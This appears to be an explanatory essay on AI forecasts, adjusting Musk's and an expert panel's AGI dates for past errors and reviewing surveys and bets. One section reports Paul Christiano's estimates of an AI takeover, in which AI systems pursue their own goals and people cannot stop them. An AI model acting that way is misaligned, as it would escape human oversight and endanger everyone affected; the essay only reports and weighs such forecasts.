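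Successes can become famous in the same way. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* credits him with predicting the excitement of 2023, training runs that cost over $100 million, and a shift in 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering. He also predicted the US restrictions on chips for China, though he dated them two years too late. These predictions are impressive, but nobody has scored every similar story from 2021, and few people would reread one that had turned out wrong.

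The survey is a better measure of Kokotajlo's skill because he answered the same questions as hundreds of others. He came 41st overall and eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3, placing him in roughly the top tenth of both groups. He still overestimated progress on RE-Bench.

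## How should today's lay and expert forecasts be read?

Elon Musk expects AI to beat people at all digital work by the end of 2027, while the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects nearly the same thing in 2050. Correcting both forecasts for similar past errors moves Musk's date to about 2030 and the median expert's to about 2037. These corrected dates depend heavily on which past errors count as similar, though, and forecasts of catastrophe can't be corrected this way.

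### Two dates for almost the same event

In late August 2026 Musk wrote on X that AI would do any purely digital task better than people by the end of 2027. He left out physical work, which he called "shaping atoms", according to the Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026). The Chinese news report *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (凤凰网, 2026) says he repeated the date in a video address to a G20 meeting on September 1. Three weeks later he gave a vaguer date, the end of 2027 or 2028, for AI outperforming people in all fields, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026). Under the marking rule, the August claim keeps its original deadline of the end of 2027.

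The panel answered a more careful question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

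The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. If it does, the median expert put the chance that it arrives by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, but put the 50% mark at 2047 if it does arrive. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

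Musk's version is stricter because it allows no exceptions, but looser because the AI could cost any amount. Those differences might explain a gap of a few years, but not one of 23 years.

### Adjusting for past errors

A reader can adjust a forecast by comparing it with past predictions made by similar people, on similar subjects and over similar time spans. It's best to choose these predictions before checking how they turned out. The reader then calculates the ratio of actual to predicted time for each one. Multiplying the new forecast's wait by a typical ratio gives an adjusted wait, and the spread of the ratios shows how wide the range around it should be.

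Musk gave AI 16 months. Only 7 of the 43 predictions by Musk that Greenberg and Travis M. scored came true on time, so a reader might start with a 16% chance that this one will too. It's harder to say how late he is likely to be. Recent forecasts about software have run only slightly late. Demis Hassabis gave 18 months for a Millennium problem and it took 20, or 1.1 times as long, and by the latest estimate, events are taking about 1.3 times as long as in the *AI 2027* scenario. But Tesla's hands-free highway driving took at least four times as long as Musk promised, and his million robotaxis have taken seven times as long so far.

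A ratio of 3 is a reasonable compromise for the middle value. If there is a 16% chance that the ratio is 1 or less, a range with the same proportions on the other side has a 16% chance of a ratio above 9. Musk's single date then becomes about one chance in six by the end of 2027 (a ratio of 1), an even chance by August 2030 (a ratio of 3), and about one chance in six of waiting past August 2038 (a ratio of 9).

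The panel's median needs to move the other way, to an earlier date. In 2016, researchers expected AI to take 35 years to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest, and it took 9. The panel forecast a FrontierMath score for 2030, and AI passed it in little more than a year. Both took roughly a quarter of the expected time. If AGI also took a quarter of the time the experts expect, their median would move from 2050 to 2032, and their 25% and 75% dates would move to 2029 and 2036.

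That would be an overcorrection, because only events that come early can be scored so far. A reader could therefore weight the shortened dates and the panel's own dates equally. The shortened dates give about a 79% chance of AGI by 2037 and the panel's dates about 21%, which average 50%. The same calculation gives a 25% chance by 2031 and a 75% chance by 2050, again assuming that AGI comes this century. The year 2050 is about five times as far away as 2031, compared with three times for the matching dates in the original forecast, so the range has widened relative to the wait.

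The two forecasts were 23 years apart and are now about seven years apart. The smaller gap isn't evidence that either date is right, because both ratios and the weights were matters of judgment, and other choices give very different dates.

| Forecast | Past prediction used for comparison | Ratio | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, end of 2027 | *AI 2027* | 1.3 | June 2028 |
| Musk, end of 2027 | Simon: machines do any human work by 1980 | At least 3.3 | 2031 or later |
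| Musk, end of 2027 | Musk: hands-free highway driving | At least 4 | End of 2031 or later |
| Panel, 2050 | AI researchers: Millennium problem in 2054 | 0.06 | 2027 |
| Panel, 2050 | AI researchers: Putnam contest in 2051 | 0.26 | 2032 |
| Panel, 2050 | AI researchers in 2016: all 32 milestones | About 1 | 2050 |
| Panel, 2050 | Michie's 1972 survey: human-level AI in 2022 | At least 1.08 | 2052 or later |
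| Panel, 2050 | Simon: machines do any human work by 1980 | At least 3.3 | 2105 or later |

The panel's date moves by more than 75 years depending on which comparison is used. Donald Michie's survey is the closest match in form because it also produced a group's median forecast for general AI decades ahead, but it is a single case from a time when computers were millions of times weaker. The Millennium problem is the most recent comparison, but a computer can check a proof, and there is no similar way to check a lawyer's advice or a manager's decision. Automating an occupation also means automating its hardest tasks. Using 0.06 for the whole economy therefore seems unwise, though someone who expects AI to automate its own research might disagree.

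### Would this have worked before?

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's scores on every benchmark examined. Someone who knew this in early 2025 might have added ten points to each forecast in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI published the results for four benchmarks scored in percentages, so we can check whether this would have improved those forecasts.

| Benchmark | Forecast | With ten points added | Result |
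|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 50% | 40.7% |
| Average error | 10.1 points | 9.8 points | |

The adjustment improved two forecasts and worsened two, and the average error barely changed. Doubling the forecasts outside the benchmarks would have had equally mixed results. It would have raised the revenue forecast from $16 billion to $32 billion, close to the actual $30.4 billion, but also doubled an estimate of public concern that was already about three times too high.

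Correcting for older errors would have made the 2016 Putnam forecast less accurate. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took 3.9 times as long to come true as they had predicted. Applying the same delay in 2016 would have moved the Putnam date from 2051 to 2152, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

The adjustment would have worked better on the panel's own benchmark forecasts. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It had already reached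 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

A reader should shift a forecast only when the same people have repeatedly missed in the same direction on the same kind of question. Otherwise, past errors are a reason to widen its range but not to shift it.

### For and against the panel

Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel's superforecasters mostly proved themselves on geopolitics, not on AI. The panel has also been slow to react to its misses. In both 2025 and 2026, it forecast where AI would rank in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by only 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. The 2026 survey closed four months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the median forecast of 2050 doesn't reflect some of the most surprising evidence.

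Still, the details make the LiveCodeBench miss look less dramatic. A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The superforecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Someone who used the panel's whole range would have been much less surprised than someone who used only the median.

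The better argument for trusting the panel is that its forecasts can be checked. It publishes definitions, probabilities and dates, so outsiders can find a consistent error and correct for it, as with the benchmarks. Most panelists were also right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. For these reasons, the panel's forecasts of how people will use AI deserve more trust than its forecasts of test scores. The 2050 date deserves a level of trust between the two, because it is about capability, but across the whole range of office work.

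### What 91% of Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the US public and its own staff what AI would be able to do by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

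The survey's figures of 91% for staff and 39% for the public are the shares of people who expected the discovery, not the probabilities they gave it. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might say they expected the discovery, but the group's forecast would still be 60%.

It will also be hard to say who was right. Nobel committees often wait decades, so they may not judge a discovery from 2029 until long after the deadline. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI's results are strongest. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two people who had built an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a generous judge could say this settled the question before the survey began. Like company leaders, Anthropic's staff have both inside knowledge and a commercial interest, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two on their forecasts. But staff and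 the public also reported different experiences with AI. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it had cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff.

### Being able to do a job and doing it

The same survey asked employed adults and Anthropic's staff how much of their own working time AI could take over by 2030. The adults said 28% on average, and the staff said 75%. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the panel's forecast for the country as 18% of work hours, up from 4.1%. The adults' figure isn't necessarily too high, because the survey asked them what AI could do, while the panel predicted how much people would use it.

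Sacher and colleagues put the answers into an economic model. According to the Korean summary, the median adult's beliefs implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Even 5.4% is roughly double the growth Americans are used to. The respondents didn't forecast these growth rates themselves, and the model may turn abilities into output more smoothly than employers do.

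Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will hold AI back more than any limit on those abilities. In medicine, for example, AI might find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone found a better way to run them. Radiologists kept their jobs despite Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, and driverless taxis work well but serve only 15 US cities. Both facts support this view, though AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which counts somewhat against it.

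Kapoor and colleagues give no date for their view, so it can't be scored as it stands, but the panel's figure could serve as a rough test. If AI assisted with half of US work hours by 2030, institutions would have slowed AI adoption less than the group expects. Their narrower claim that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research is easier to refute. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

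Past forecasts of deployment have been both too high and too low, so there is little reason to move the panel's 18% up or down. If we allow for an error as large as the one on revenue, about a factor of two, the range is 9 to 36%.

Robots are an exception, because the dates predicted for them have nearly all been too early. Musk told the G20 meeting that there would be more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each at least five times as productive as a person. Given his record of predictions about cars, a reader can assume with some confidence that this will take longer than ten years, though nobody knows how much longer.

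### A forecast nobody can mark as true

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto on November 9, 2026, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would lower it.

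A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. His one-year and three-year risk figures are consistent because he thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, while a 50% risk over three years works out at about 21% a year.

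Retellings have already made the warning stronger. Wells's subtitle says that AI "will probably kill most of us". The quotation in the article says only that an AI accident is the most likely way for most people in the room to die. That could be true even if the chance of dying that way were well below 50%, as long as every other cause were less likely.

The adjustment used for Musk and the panel doesn't work for forecasts of an AI takeover. There have been no takeovers, so there are no past ratios to use, and after one, people might no longer be keeping records. A year without a takeover would also be weak evidence about the risk. Someone who began the year thinking that the chance of a takeover that year was equally likely to be 10% or 1% should end it only 52% confident in the 1% figure. A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament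 was not correlated with participants' views of long-run risk.

Readers can still examine the board member's reasons. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence of rapid progress, but mathematics is where answers are easiest to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones. Overpowering a government would be an extremely open-ended task. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether ability in mathematics carries over to messier work, and later tests can show whether it does well before anyone learns whether a takeover was coming.

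His forecast of superintelligence is easier to test, although it applies only if developers don't slow down. Someone who thinks his 10% chance of a takeover is five times too high still believes there is a 2% chance of a disaster that people might not recover from, and so could accept much of his advice.

### When the forecasts come due

In the table, "by 2030" means by the end of 2030. The table includes a few bets and predictions from earlier sections. Early results will favor people who expect rapid progress, because their forecasts can come true before the deadline but can't fail until it passes.

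| Date | Forecast | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | AI completes tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) or 3 hours (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| End of 2026 | 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies have a year's experience or less (experts) | 7% in late 2025 |
| End of 2026 | Top AI companies are worth $13 million to $21 million per employee (experts, 50% range) | $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 |
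| November 2027 | AI takeover, about 10%; superintelligence, about a third without a slowdown (Christiano) | Neither |
| End of 2027 | AI beats people at all digital work (Musk) | No |
| End of 2027 | AI can do at least eight of ten hard tasks (Brundage, against Marcus) | About four probable |
| End of 2027 | Three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion, 5% (all three groups) | Open |
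| Start of 2028 | Driverless taxis have not reached 50 of the 100 biggest US cities (Brooks) | 15 cities |
| End of 2028 | AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success, 50% (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| January 2029 | AI gets As on five of six of Caplan's exams (Barnett, against Caplan) | Open |
| November 2029 | AI takeover, "high risk" (Christiano) | No |
| End of 2030 | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery (91% of Anthropic's responding staff, 39% of US adults) | Disputable |
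| End of 2030 | AI assists with 18% of US work hours (experts) | 4.1% when forecast |
| End of 2030 | Very large data centers have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts (experts) | 36 gigawatts in 2024 |
| September 2036 | More than a billion humanoid robots (Musk) | No |

The forecasts in the first row will probably be too low, since AI had passed the public's figure and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left. The hiring forecast will be more informative, because the experts expected almost no change in junior hiring through 2040, no matter how good AI becomes.
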